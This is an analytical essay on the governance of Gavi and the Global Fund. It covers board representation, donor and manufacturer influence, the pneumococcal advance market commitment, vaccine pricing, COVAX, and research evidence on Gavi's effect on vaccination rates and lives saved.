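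The State Department said it expected to resume its place on Gavi's Board. In a statement the next day, Gavi (2026) thanked the United States but mentioned neither the seat nor thimerosal, and it is unclear whether the United States has returned since. In July 2026 Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway and the European Commission held all five donor seats. For the United States to return with a vote, one of them would have to give up its seat or let the United States join its group, or the Board would have to create another seat.

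### A malaria grant from outside the boardroom

Private donors can also change what Gavi does without holding a Board seat. In December 2025 the Board lowered the limit on Gavi's support for malaria vaccination from 85 to 70 per cent in areas where malaria transmission is moderate or high. Gavi would keep supporting countries already above the new limit as before in 2026, then reduce its support in steps over 2027 and 2028. A country where Gavi was paying to vaccinate 850,000 of a million children would have to find other money for 150,000 of them or stop vaccinating them.

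Board members broadly supported the new limit, though some feared that countries would lose momentum and that manufacturers would see it as a bad sign. Implementing countries' governments could vote on the decision, but only on how to divide the money, and the real problem was the shortage of money. The seat for English-speaking African countries, which include large users of the vaccine such as Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya, was empty at that meeting.

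"This created a lot of anxiety; many ministers called," Nishtar told Rigby (2026) in *Gavi set to restore malaria vaccine funding for countries*, and Gavi looked for money to avoid the cut. In November 2026 it announced a grant of up to $214 million from GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for giving opportunities that do the most good per dollar. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and would let Gavi raise the limit back to 85 per cent.

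The increase is not final because the Board still has to approve the grant at its December 2026 meeting, according to *Gavi Secures $214m to Reverse Malaria Vaccine Funding Cuts* (Addeh, 2026). The Board is unlikely to refuse. Twenty-five African countries now give the vaccine routinely. In those that had done so for at least a year by the end of 2025, an average of 80 per cent of children in the areas covered had received a first dose and 70 per cent a third.

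This influence is much more welcome than the American demand over thimerosal. Gavi asked for the money, recipient governments wanted it, and malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children. But the grant still affects Gavi's priorities. At the December 2025 meeting, members asked that any extra money go first to fragile and humanitarian settings, where about half of the children who have received no vaccines live. The $214 million will go to malaria because the donors chose that purpose. Gavi loses nothing by accepting it, but will need another donor to help the children the Board wanted to put first.

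GiveWell is also working with the Global Fund. The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) announced an initial $55 million for prevention and treatment in African countries. If grants like these become common, the boards will spend less time setting their own priorities and more time deciding whether to accept a donor's.

### Two votes for 46 African countries

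Recipient governments have asked for more seats. On the Global Fund's Board, 22 countries in eastern and southern Africa share one vote, and 24 in western and central Africa share another. The African Constituency Bureau, which supports both groups, wants at least one more. The two groups hold 10 per cent of the Board's votes, but the Bureau points out that their countries have about 70 per cent of the world's people living with HIV and 96 per cent of malaria cases, and receive more than 70 per cent of the Fund's money.

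Sharing a seat is also difficult for countries that have little in common. The Bureau gives the example of South Africa and South Sudan, whose views one Board member has to represent. When the Board discusses how to influence medicine markets, South Africa wants help producing more of its own drugs. South Sudan has almost no drug industry, and its priority is to build a health ministry that the Fund will trust to manage grants, which only UN agencies have done there.

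The gap looks even wider country by country. *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* divides each vote equally among the countries that share it. The United States, with its own seat, had 5 per cent of the votes, while Burundi, one of 20 countries then in its group, had 0.25 per cent. The article also says that about 20 high-income countries have as many votes as about 170 others. That is true of the two voting groups as a whole, but both include non-government members. Donor governments have eight votes and recipient governments have seven.

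The Bureau relies partly on the share of money that Africa receives, which is awkward because a donor could argue just as easily that votes should follow money given. The argument from disease is better because it depends on who will suffer if the Board makes a mistake.

According to the Bureau, opponents of a new seat say that NGOs and affected communities already speak for Africans, or that the eastern Mediterranean seat covers North Africa. Neither objection is strong, because an NGO can't commit a health ministry to a budget, and the malaria problem in Egypt or Morocco is very different from Nigeria's.

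A more serious difficulty is the balance between the two groups of ten. The Board could give Africa a seat that another region or an NGO now holds, or it could enlarge the implementer group and perhaps the donor group too. The effects on the implementer group's vote, with every member present, would be:

| Change | Votes in the group | Votes to approve | Votes to block | African votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
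| None | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| One African seat replaces another seat | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| One African seat added | 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Two African seats replace other seats | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Two African seats added | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

With a third African seat, the two African regions would need one ally to block a motion, whether or not the Board grew. Four seats would give them a veto if the two new seats replaced existing ones, but not if they were added to the Board. Other recipients have reason to resist some versions of the reform, because a region or an NGO delegation might lose its seat. Donors would lose little formal power under any of these changes, because a motion would still need their group's approval.

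The main objection donors can make openly is that a bigger board would be slower. People interviewed for *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* described some of the larger boards as unwieldy and thought that balancing so many constituencies made decisions slow and inefficient. Short terms were another weakness, because members leave soon after learning the work. Efficiency is a fair concern when both organisations are cutting staff, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who already has a seat.

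When the Global Fund's Board discussed its own workings in July 2026, some implementing countries called for a review of its composition so that it would better reflect the countries most affected by the three diseases. Other members wanted shorter agendas and more work between meetings. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports that many constituencies warned against shrinking delegations or doing more work outside formal meetings without checking how this would affect groups with fewer resources. A minister with two advisers can't follow a dozen informal discussions as easily as a large donor's aid department can.

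By the standards of the field, poorer countries have a fairly large share of the votes on both boards. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* counted 1,001 seats on the governing bodies of 73 health partnerships. Governments of high-income countries held 17 per cent of them, and governments of all other countries together held less than 12 per cent. Implementing-country governments have a larger share than that of the votes on both the Global Fund and Gavi boards.

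### Gavi's review of its own Board

Recipient governments at Gavi have organised an Implementing Country Caucus, which is pressing for stronger representation on the Board, more leadership posts on committees and greater diversity among the nine unaffiliated members. The last request may be the easiest to meet, because Gavi could appoint more people from poorer countries to existing seats. One of the nine, Awa Marie Coll Seck, is a former health minister of Senegal.

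The Governance Committee set up a task force to respond. At a meeting in March 2026, its chair, Omar Abdi of UNICEF, noted that the charters did not bar implementing-country representatives from leading that committee or the Programme and Policy Committee. Abdi also suggested considering one as a future Vice-Chair of the Board. allAfrica reported that Ethiopia's Mekdes Daba became both Vice-Chair and head of the Governance Committee that July. This may help recipients more than another vote would, because a committee's head helps decide what it discusses.

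Gavi's *Governance Committee meeting* (2026) describes the problem as one of "voice and power" in the Board's decisions, which members wanted to solve without making the Board much larger. The committee discussed how to strengthen the voice of implementing countries with none of their representatives present. Representatives of the Gates Foundation, three donor constituencies, the vaccine industry, civil society, WHO and UNICEF took part, but the attendance list includes neither of the two delegates from implementing countries whom the Board had appointed to the committee, Hamed Yaqoob Sheikh and Sylvain Yuma Ramazani.

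Gavi has left the larger questions to an evaluation of its Board and committees in 2026. In March the committee agreed on terms for hiring an outside firm. It wanted a more ambitious review than earlier ones, one that would cover the Board's membership, skills and financial oversight, how much the Board should delegate, and how recipients could play a larger part. Members disagreed about whether the evaluators should consider only improvements to the present structure or also an entirely different one.

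Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026) adds that the committee will oversee the evaluation and continue to shape its scope and methods. Several of the members with the most to lose from a redesign, including the Gates Foundation and the vaccine industry, will therefore help decide what the evaluators examine. An outside firm can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but the committee would do better to let the evaluators consider every seat, including the foundation's permanent one.

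### Changing who pays

Donors could still withhold money if recipients had more seats. *Is global health security worth 0.01% of our gross domestic product?* (2025) therefore proposes that all countries, rich and poor, move towards paying assessed contributions, which are shares set in advance. It argues that voluntary contributions create an unhealthy balance of power because contributors can threaten to withdraw.

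The article suggests total contributions of 0.01 per cent of world GDP, or $11.5 billion a year, as a guide. That would provide $6 billion for the Global Fund, $2 billion each for Gavi and WHO, and $1.5 billion for the Pandemic Fund. Poorer countries would contribute money as well as receive it, which would strengthen their claim to more votes. The article also calls for an overhaul of the Global Fund's governance to accompany the change.

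The sum is small compared with national budgets, but the plan would require governments to accept an obligation they avoided when they set up both organisations. Some governments might still not pay. WHO, for example, charges its members dues, and it refuses to recognise the American withdrawal because the United States has not paid what it owes.

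## Evidence on prices, vaccine choices and company conduct

If manufacturers gain much from their seats on Gavi's Board, the effects should show in the prices Gavi pays, the vaccines it buys or the way companies treat it. The evidence is mostly about Gavi, because the Global Fund's one business member may have nothing to sell to the Fund. The best-documented case is a subsidy for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Donors put up the money in 2007, when the disease was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

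### How the pneumococcal subsidy worked

The subsidy was an advance market commitment, in which donors promise, before any company supplies a product, to top up its price if it meets set criteria. The economist Michael Kremer had suggested the idea in 2000 to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, but by 2007 pneumococcal vaccines needed little more research. Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already sold one in rich countries, and both Wyeth and GSK were testing versions that covered more of the strains found in poorer countries. The donors' $1.5 billion was mainly meant to persuade companies to build enough factory capacity for poor countries years earlier than they otherwise would.

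A company that joined had to sign a ten-year contract to supply a set number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi's target was 200 million doses a year. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* gives the example of a company that promises 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, and so earns a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The company receives this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its supply, so it receives up to $7 for each of those doses and up to $3.50 for each later one.

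GSK and Pfizer signed in March 2010. According to Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, each promised 30 million doses a year and qualified for $225 million. At the maximum price, the average over a whole contract was:

300 million doses × $3.50 = $1,050 million

($1,050 million + $225 million) ÷ 300 million doses = $4.25 a dose

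A child needs three doses, so a full course cost $12.75, compared with $10.50 without the subsidy. The subsidy was worth more to the companies because they received it early. For a company that sold 30 million doses a year and discounted future income at 10 per cent a year, the contract was worth as much as a flat price of about $4.55 a dose.

The $7 price, the subject of much of the early argument, mattered less than it seemed to. The Center for Global Development's *Dispute over Pneumococcal Vaccine Initiative* (2009) compares it with a price of $10. A company owed $750 million would collect the full amount at either price, after about 115 million doses at $10 or 214 million at $7.

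The $3.50 ceiling had much larger consequences, because it applied to every dose and Gavi had to pay most of it from its ordinary budget. According to Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, planners in 2006 expected countries to pay $1 a dose and Gavi nothing. By 2009 they expected countries to pay about 20 cents and Gavi $3.30, or $6.6 billion for 2 billion doses. Dalberg calls this change a leading cause of Gavi's funding crisis in 2011, which supports Light's claim that Gavi's own decisions were to blame for much of the crisis.

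### Who set the price

Companies had a say in the design but did not set the price. A working group at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, produced the plan in 2005. Two of the group's 24 members refused to endorse its report. One of them, Donald Light, objected in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light 2005) to promising companies as much revenue as they would earn from a major Western drug. In 2006, a committee of 13 experts, eight of them representing developing countries, took seven weeks to choose pneumococcal disease as the target.

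Ten experts then reworked the design while officials from the Gates Foundation and the British government observed. Their report, the Economic Expert Group's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2008), drew on consultations with industry. Manufacturers asked for simple payments and were content to be paid in dollars, and the group recommended both. It also suggested that donors take on some of the risk that countries would order too little. UNICEF later agreed to buy at least 20 per cent of GSK's promised supply in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, whatever countries ordered.

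The group's most important change made the scheme more demanding for companies by tying the subsidy to how much they promised to supply. Under the original plan, a company could have collected the subsidy without building much capacity. Snyder, who served on the group, later modelled both versions with two colleagues. Under the original plan, a single supplier in the model produced only 55 million doses a year, because a bigger factory would have brought in the same subsidy sooner but cost more to build. Under the revised plan, the same firm produced all 200 million.

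A second working group recommended the price. It consisted of four of the experts and officials from Gavi, UNICEF and the World Bank. Dalberg reports that the planners decided against negotiating with manufacturers and held only a few discussions and briefings with them. In early talks, the companies had mentioned $10 to $20 a dose. Only one member of the two groups had worked in the vaccine industry, and Dalberg thought more such experience would have helped.

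MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) similarly argues that the ceiling might have been lower if the planners had had better cost data and more experts in economics or the vaccine business. This is in tension with MSF's wish to keep companies away from Gavi's decisions, although Gavi could hire a retired vaccine executive without giving a current supplier a vote.

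The companies' main advantage was knowing their own costs, which the planners didn't, and a company could benefit from this without a seat on Gavi's Board. Consultants' estimates ran from less than $1 a dose to more than $3.25. The planners wanted both GSK and Pfizer to take part, so that Gavi wouldn't depend on one supplier, and they believed one company's costs were much higher than the other's. They therefore set a single price ceiling high enough for the more expensive producer. Dalberg estimates that this raised the ceiling by 30 to 40 per cent, which implies that $2.50 to $2.70 might have been enough to attract the cheaper company alone. Over 2 billion doses, the difference would come to between $1.6 billion and $2 billion, more than the subsidy fund.

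Attending meetings about the scheme did not guarantee a large share of the money. By 2020 Pfizer and GSK had received $1.238 billion of the fund and the Serum Institute of India $75 million. MSF quotes a Serum director who had attended almost every meeting and had long expected "maybe a few crumbs". GSK held the Board seat for manufacturers in industrialised countries until 2011, yet Pfizer got the same terms in the first contracts. This is only weak evidence against the seat's value, since GSK was supposed to represent Pfizer too.

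Companies may have had more influence over the choice of disease. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, warn that a company with a nearly finished vaccine has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea. They add that planners who have already chosen a disease and set the money aside care more about reaching a deal than about saving money. The pneumococcal scheme fits both warnings, but they are general and do not describe anything GSK or Wyeth did. Dalberg mentions another possible reason: the committee was rushing to be ready for a G8 summit, and there was better data on diseases with vaccines in late-stage trials.

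### What donors got for the money

Kremer and colleagues, who all helped to design the scheme, report that 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine by 2016. They also report that more than 150 million children have received it and that it has saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, saving a year of healthy life cost about $83, which is very cheap for health spending.

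But these figures mostly show that the vaccine is good, and Gavi might have bought it without a special subsidy. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. For a rough idea, they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over much the same period without an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown as slowly as that of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

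The comparison probably makes the subsidy look too effective. For rotavirus, Kremer and colleagues count from 2006, when countries first introduced the vaccine. But according to Dalberg, WHO did not recommend it for low-income countries until 2009, because the earlier trial data covered only Europe and Latin America. Missing trial data may therefore explain part of the five-year difference. GSK also seems to have begun planning its large vaccine plant in Singapore, aimed at poorer countries, before talks on the subsidy started.

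MSF gives a less favourable account, drawing on Dalberg's work and a later evaluation for Gavi, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015). Pfizer and GSK built only as much capacity as their contracts required, and those contracts rested on forecasts that were too low. Between 2012 and 2014, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses. Twenty-three countries had to delay introducing the vaccine, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. These shortages don't contradict the estimate of lives saved, because the scheme may have brought vaccines to many children sooner and still served donors poorly.

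Whether donors overpaid depends on costs that the companies keep secret. GSK defends its price by pointing to the vaccine's complexity, which it compares to combining 11 vaccines in one. Dalberg assumed that a company would want an annual return of 10 to 20 per cent. The two companies earned that much or more in most of its scenarios, and a low-cost producer selling 750 million doses could have done so without any subsidy, though a high-cost producer probably could not.

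Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have agreed to a lower price, since both kept supplying at $2.90. But they argue that offering too little was the more dangerous mistake, because children would die if the companies refused. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the risk of refusal at $2 was only 4 per cent.

They warn that this figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as a simpler calculation shows. Snyder and colleagues valued the health benefit of a dose at $8.50. Leaving the subsidy aside, that gives a net benefit of $5 at a price of $3.50 and $6.50 at $2. The lower offer then has the higher expected benefit unless the risk of refusal is above 23 per cent. The planners may well have been too cautious with donors' money, but economists who had no vaccine to sell also saw reasons for caution.

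### Cheaper rotavirus and five-in-one vaccines

In 2011 MSF argued that manufacturers' seats on Gavi's board made it hard to deal with high prices. Gavi's chair at the time, Dagfinn Høybråten, hoped that manufacturers from developing countries would help to bring prices down. Price changes over the next two years supported Høybråten's view. In April 2012 the price of rotavirus vaccine fell by two-thirds under new contracts with two companies. A year later, the Indian five-in-one vaccine was priced 45 per cent below the previous year's average. That figure exaggerates the fall a little, because it compares one cheap supplier's price with the average for all suppliers.

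So company seats didn't prevent large price cuts, but that doesn't mean they caused them. Manufacturers also had seats throughout Gavi's first decade, when prices fell less than its founders had hoped. Klabbers describes more direct causes. For rotavirus, UNICEF paid for some of the vaccine in advance and signed a five-year contract, so the makers recovered their investment sooner and knew how much they would sell. For the five-in-one vaccine, Gavi promised to pay for a set number of doses (a volume guarantee), and the Gates Foundation funded technical help.

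A volume guarantee lowers the price by spreading fixed costs over more doses. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and each dose costs 80 cents to make. A company that expects to sell 100 million doses must charge $1.80 a dose to break even. With a guaranteed order for 250 million, it can break even at $1.20. In return, Gavi takes on the risk of paying for doses that countries don't want. UNICEF's rules allowed it to make such promises only if it already had the money, so Gavi used its own finances to back the guarantee.

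It is hard to say how much of the fall came from guarantees and how much from new competitors, because Gavi often used both at once. The cases differ enough to give some idea:

| Vaccine | Price | Help from the buyer | New supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumococcal, first two tenders | Both companies bid the $3.50 maximum | Subsidy, ten-year contracts and limited purchase guarantee | No |
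| Rotavirus, 2012 | Fell by two-thirds | Early payment and five-year contracts | No |
| Five-in-one, 2013 | $1.19, against an average of $2.17 a year earlier | Volume guarantee | Yes |
| Pneumococcal, early 2020 | $2.90 from Pfizer and GSK, about $2 from Serum | Subsidy and ten-year contracts | Serum was about to start |

Prices fell sharply under the rotavirus contracts without a new supplier, but generous terms alone didn't produce a sharp fall under the pneumococcal contracts. Pfizer and GSK bid the maximum price when they had no competitor, and ten years later their price was only 17 per cent lower. Serum then offered its vaccine for almost a third less than theirs. In all of these cases, a company seat on the board probably mattered less than whether Gavi could buy from another seller.

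Critics can point out that the price cuts of 2012 and 2013 came just after the Board began sending manufacturers out of some discussions. The manufacturers had also left the Executive Committee, UNICEF had started publishing prices, and Gavi had adopted a more aggressive purchasing strategy. Nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these changes. But Gavi later let manufacturers back into those discussions, and the five-in-one vaccine kept getting cheaper. In 2016 UNICEF announced an average price of 84 cents for the following three years. In November 2025, Gavi and UNICEF announced a deal to cut the price of Serum's R21 malaria vaccine from about $4 to $2.99 a dose.

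The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which buys vaccines for countries in the Americas, answers to governments and gives companies no vote. In 2010 it paid $20 a dose for Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues put the price for lower-income countries in the Americas at $12 or more a decade later, about four times what Gavi paid. Keeping companies off the board therefore doesn't guarantee low prices. But companies charge richer countries more, and many of PAHO's members are richer than the countries Gavi supports, so the difference isn't evidence that company seats save money.

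PAHO's purchasing rules also show how companies can win concessions outside Gavi's Board. Its standard contract forbids a manufacturer to sell the same vaccine more cheaply elsewhere. GSK and Pfizer worried that the low price for Gavi would oblige them to charge Latin American countries the same. After lengthy talks, PAHO gave them a formal exemption in August 2011. The companies could hold out for the exemption because Gavi had no other source of the vaccine.

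### Which vaccines countries received

Gavi's Board decides which diseases to cover, but countries have some choice between products. If a Board seat helped a company sell its own vaccine, GSK's pneumococcal vaccine should have sold well. Snyder and colleagues list the first 19 countries that Gavi approved for pneumococcal vaccine. By spring 2011, 17 of them had settled on a product, with 15 to receive Pfizer's and two GSK's.

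The preference for Pfizer's vaccine, which covers 13 strains of the disease while GSK's covers ten, caused practical problems. In 2012 GSK had 12 million doses to spare, yet Bolivia and Senegal chose to wait until early 2013 for Pfizer's. UNICEF bought GSK's surplus for delivery the following year. This benefited GSK, but UNICEF had good reasons to do it, since it expected a shortage and wanted to encourage GSK to keep expanding.

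It is harder to judge whether manufacturers affect the choice of diseases, where their interests usually coincide. Several of the vaccines that the Board guaranteed in December 2025, such as the one against HPV, matter a great deal to large manufacturers. These vaccines also prevent many deaths, so a board without companies might have chosen the same ones. At the same meeting, the Board set a lower cap on malaria vaccination, which went against suppliers' interests. Gavi says the members of the team that designed the country budgets came from the Programme and Policy Committee and a group of independent experts, but the minutes don't record whether a manufacturers' delegate to that committee took part.

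### COVAX and the companies' other customers

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test of the idea that a seat commits companies to Gavi's goals. In 2020 Gavi, CEPI and WHO set up COVAX to buy vaccines for countries worldwide. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022, when many people in rich countries had already received a third dose.

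Rich governments had ordered Covid-19 vaccines directly from the manufacturers. By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which had about 14 per cent of the world's people. COVAX was still raising money then and could not place orders of that size.

Two members of IFPMA made very different commitments to COVAX. AstraZeneca agreed in June 2020 to provide 300 million doses, before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked. Pfizer agreed in January 2021 to provide up to 40 million, about 2 per cent of the 2 billion it planned to make that year. Both companies belonged to the same board constituency, so the seat can't explain the difference. AstraZeneca had promised to sell without profit during the pandemic, while Pfizer had rich customers who would pay far more.

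COVAX also relied heavily on Serum, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence and belongs to DCVMN. By late March 2021 Serum had supplied 28 million doses, and COVAX expected up to 90 million more by the end of April. But India was facing a huge wave of infections and its government held back exports, so Serum did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Neither a board seat nor a contract could have made Serum ship vaccines that the Indian government wanted to keep.

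Donor governments on Gavi's Board behaved much as the companies did. They paid into COVAX but also bought large quantities of vaccine early for their own populations. Board members evidently didn't feel bound to put Gavi first when they had voters or shareholders to satisfy. Companies might have done even less for COVAX without ties to Gavi, but the large differences among companies suggest that each followed its own business plan.

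Firmer contracts might have helped more. Gavi described its COVAX fund for 92 poorer countries and territories as an advance market commitment. *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 appraisal of pandemic financing, points out that people often confuse such schemes with advance purchase commitments. The pneumococcal fund offered the same terms to any company with a suitable vaccine, but for COVAX Gavi had to negotiate a separate deal with each manufacturer, competing with governments that could pay more and had ordered earlier. *Risky business*, a critical study of COVAX, argues that small contractual details can determine whether a subsidy to companies is reasonable or a waste of aid.

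COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. It was short of cash when early orders would have mattered most, but had more than it could use once vaccines were plentiful. Its pandemic vaccine pool still held $1.9 billion in December 2025.

### The problem of proving influence

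Gavi's published records are not enough to determine how much influence the manufacturers have. The minutes record decisions and recusals but generally not how each member voted. Even a full list of votes would be of limited use, because manufacturers can influence a proposal long before the Board considers it. Staff may also drop an idea because they expect suppliers to object, and then there is nothing to record.

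Papers from earlier stages would be more informative. If Gavi published successive drafts of its purchasing strategy, with each constituency's comments, outsiders could see which changes followed a manufacturer's request. The Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee has good reason to keep current prices and bids secret, but Gavi could release the committee's papers after several years. Outsiders also lack data on companies' production costs, so they cannot tell whether a price cut from $3.50 to $2.90 is a real concession or a small reduction in a very large profit.

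There is also no good comparison between boards. PAHO serves richer countries than Gavi does, CEPI mainly funds vaccine development, and Unitaid covers many kinds of medical products. A fair test would need another organisation that buys the same vaccines for equally poor countries without giving companies a seat, and Gavi is so large that no such organisation exists.

Researchers could learn more by checking whether a company sells more to Gavi, or gets better prices, while one of its executives holds a Board seat than in the years before and after. UNICEF publishes what it pays each supplier, and Gavi publishes the names of its Board members. Crucell's experience would count against a large effect. But terms last about three years and contracts can run for ten, so the benefits of a seat might appear only after its holder had left. Such a study would also miss any benefits that manufacturers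 had won for the whole industry.

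## Evidence on whether these boards produce better results

Company seats on Gavi's Board have had no clear effect on prices, but a mixed board could still be worth having if it makes an organisation work better. Supporters of mixed boards often cite the millions of lives that Gavi and the Global Fund have helped to save. Independent research supports the claim that Gavi has done a lot of good, though probably less than its own figures suggest. There is much less evidence that either organisation's board is the reason for its results.

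### Did Gavi raise vaccination rates?

Gavi's first Board allowed only countries with a national income of $1,000 a person or less in 1998 to apply for vaccines. Bolivia, at $1,010, had to wait until 2002, when its income had fallen to $990. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) used this rule to test Gavi's work by comparing countries just below the limit with countries just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Countries with incomes of $950 and $1,050 should be alike in most other ways, so if vaccination rates are much higher just below the limit, Gavi is the likely cause.

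They found almost no difference for older vaccines. The diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (DPT) vaccine cost about 10 cents a child in 2001, and many countries near the limit were already buying it. When Gavi sent them free doses, they bought fewer of their own. The Center for Global Development's *Understanding Gavi's Impact on Vaccination Rates* concludes that many of Gavi's vaccines went to people who would have got them anyway. An updated version, *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019), reported that Gavi had supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75 per cent of infants, yet vaccination rates had risen by less than ten percentage points.

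This is less wasteful than it sounds, because a government that saved money on vaccines could spend it on other health care. Gavi may also have lowered the price of new vaccines for countries above the limit, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. The result applies only to Gavi's richest recipients, and Dykstra and colleagues say that Gavi may have done much more for the poorest countries.

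Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, included those countries and reached a much more favourable result. They compared 51 countries that were eligible for Gavi's help throughout 1995 to 2016 with 37 somewhat richer ones that never were. Their method, difference in differences, credits Gavi with the amount by which vaccination coverage rose more in the eligible countries than in the others. They estimated a gain of 12 percentage points for DPT (95 per cent confidence interval 6.6 to 17.5) and 8.8 points for measles.

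Jaupart and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the small number of countries near the income limit, which can make a real gain of several points hard to detect. The choice of countries also matters. When they applied their own method to the kind of countries Dykstra and colleagues had studied, the gains shrank by about half but remained statistically significant. Low initial vaccination rates seem to matter more than low income. Without the countries that had vaccinated fewer than 60 per cent of children against DPT in the late 1990s, the gain fell to 7.2 points.

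The broader comparison also has a weakness, because poor countries may have been catching up for reasons unrelated to Gavi. Vaccination rates in the two groups followed similar paths before 2000, and controlling for debt relief and other health aid made little difference. But when Jaupart and colleagues controlled for schooling, urbanisation and political rights, the DPT gain fell from 12 points to 6.8. The measles result also needs explaining, because Gavi did not fund a second dose until 2004 or a first dose until 2012. Dykstra and colleagues had used measles as a placebo test for that reason, and found no effect. Jaupart and colleagues attribute the gain to Gavi's general support for immunisation services and supply chains. They may be right, but a large gain for a vaccine that Gavi hardly funded would also be expected if these countries were improving anyway.

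Gavi also paid governments a bonus for vaccinating more children, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how many they had vaccinated. Household surveys, which avoid this problem, still showed a gain of 8.2 points for DPT.

*Effective Foreign Aid* (Shastry and Tortorice, 2021) compares different vaccines within the same country, which avoids comparing poor countries with richer ones. From 2013 Senegal received Gavi money for a measles and rubella vaccine but not for BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine. Between 2011 and 2015 its measles coverage rose by 5.6 percentage points and its BCG coverage by 1.8, a difference of 3.8. Niger received no Gavi money for either vaccine in those years, and coverage of both rose by 7.4 points. The comparison therefore gives an estimate of 3.8 points for Gavi's effect on measles coverage in Senegal.

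Shastry and Tortorice (2025), in *Effective Health Aid*, drew on many such comparisons and found a modest average gain, but a large one for newer vaccines:

| Study | What it compares | Gain in vaccination rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dykstra and colleagues | Countries just below and just above the income limit | Almost none for DPT, under 10 points for hepatitis B |
| Jaupart and colleagues | 51 eligible and 37 ineligible countries, before and after 2000 | 12 points for DPT, 9 for measles |
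| Shastry and Tortorice | Vaccines with and without Gavi's money, in the same countries | 2 to 5 points on average, 10 to 20 for newer vaccines |

These results can be reconciled because Gavi could add little where governments already bought cheap vaccines for most children, but it made a large difference with vaccines such as those against pneumococcal disease and rotavirus, which hardly any poor country had before Gavi paid for them.

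### How many lives Gavi has saved

Estimates of lives saved vary even more. Gavi says its programmes have prevented more than 23 million future deaths since 2000, as allAfrica reported. Shastry and Tortorice estimate about 1.5 million, at a cost of about $9,000 per life saved. Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Shastry and Tortorice count deaths in childhood, while Gavi's total also includes deaths that would have come decades later, for instance from cervical cancer. They also try to leave out children who would have got the vaccine without Gavi's support.

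Jaupart and colleagues estimated that Gavi had saved about 9 million lives by 2016, close to Gavi's own figure at the time, at a cost of $118 each. Those two figures are inconsistent. Gavi had paid out $6.1 billion by 2013, according to Dykstra and colleagues, and about $1.5 billion a year after that. Divided among 9 million lives, that spending comes to nearly $1,200 each.

Shastry and Tortorice's mortality results are also less certain than their vaccination results. Across all countries, Gavi's support seemed to prevent 6.2 infant deaths per 1,000 births. When they compared only the richer eligible countries with the poorer ineligible ones, the estimate fell to about one death per 1,000, too small to distinguish from zero. They suspect that child mortality was already changing differently in eligible and ineligible countries before Gavi began.

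Gavi is a very good use of aid money even at $9,000 per life saved. But the figure of 23 million lives saved does not prove that its model works, because it measures what vaccines achieved, and only part of that depended on Gavi.

### The children Gavi missed

Gavi beat most of its targets for 2021 to 2025, despite the pandemic. The figures below come from Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026) and *CEO's Report*, and from allAfrica's *9.5m Children Received No Routine Vaccine in 57 Countries in 2025*.

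| Goal | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children immunised, 2021–2025 | 300 million | 351 million |
| New vaccines added to routine programmes | 82 | 110 |
| Girls vaccinated against HPV | 86 million | Reached early |
| Vaccine markets in acceptable health | 10 | 11 |
| Infants without any routine vaccine in 2025 | 6.9 million | 9.5 million |

The important failure is in the last line. Gavi calls these infants "zero-dose" children, meaning that they reached their first birthday without a single dose of a DPT vaccine. Their number was 25 per cent below its pandemic peak in 2021 but 4 per cent above its 2019 level, partly because births had increased. Nigeria alone had about 2.2 million of them. Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2025) had warned the Board in December 2025 that this was the only main target Gavi would miss. To meet it, according to Gavi's *Technical Report*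 (2026), the number would have had to fall by 32 per cent in a single year.

The zero-dose figure slightly understates Gavi's results because it covers only infants and so leaves out children who are vaccinated later. Countries report that a special campaign vaccinated about 21 million children aged one to five between the pandemic and March 2026, 14 million of whom had never had a vaccine before.

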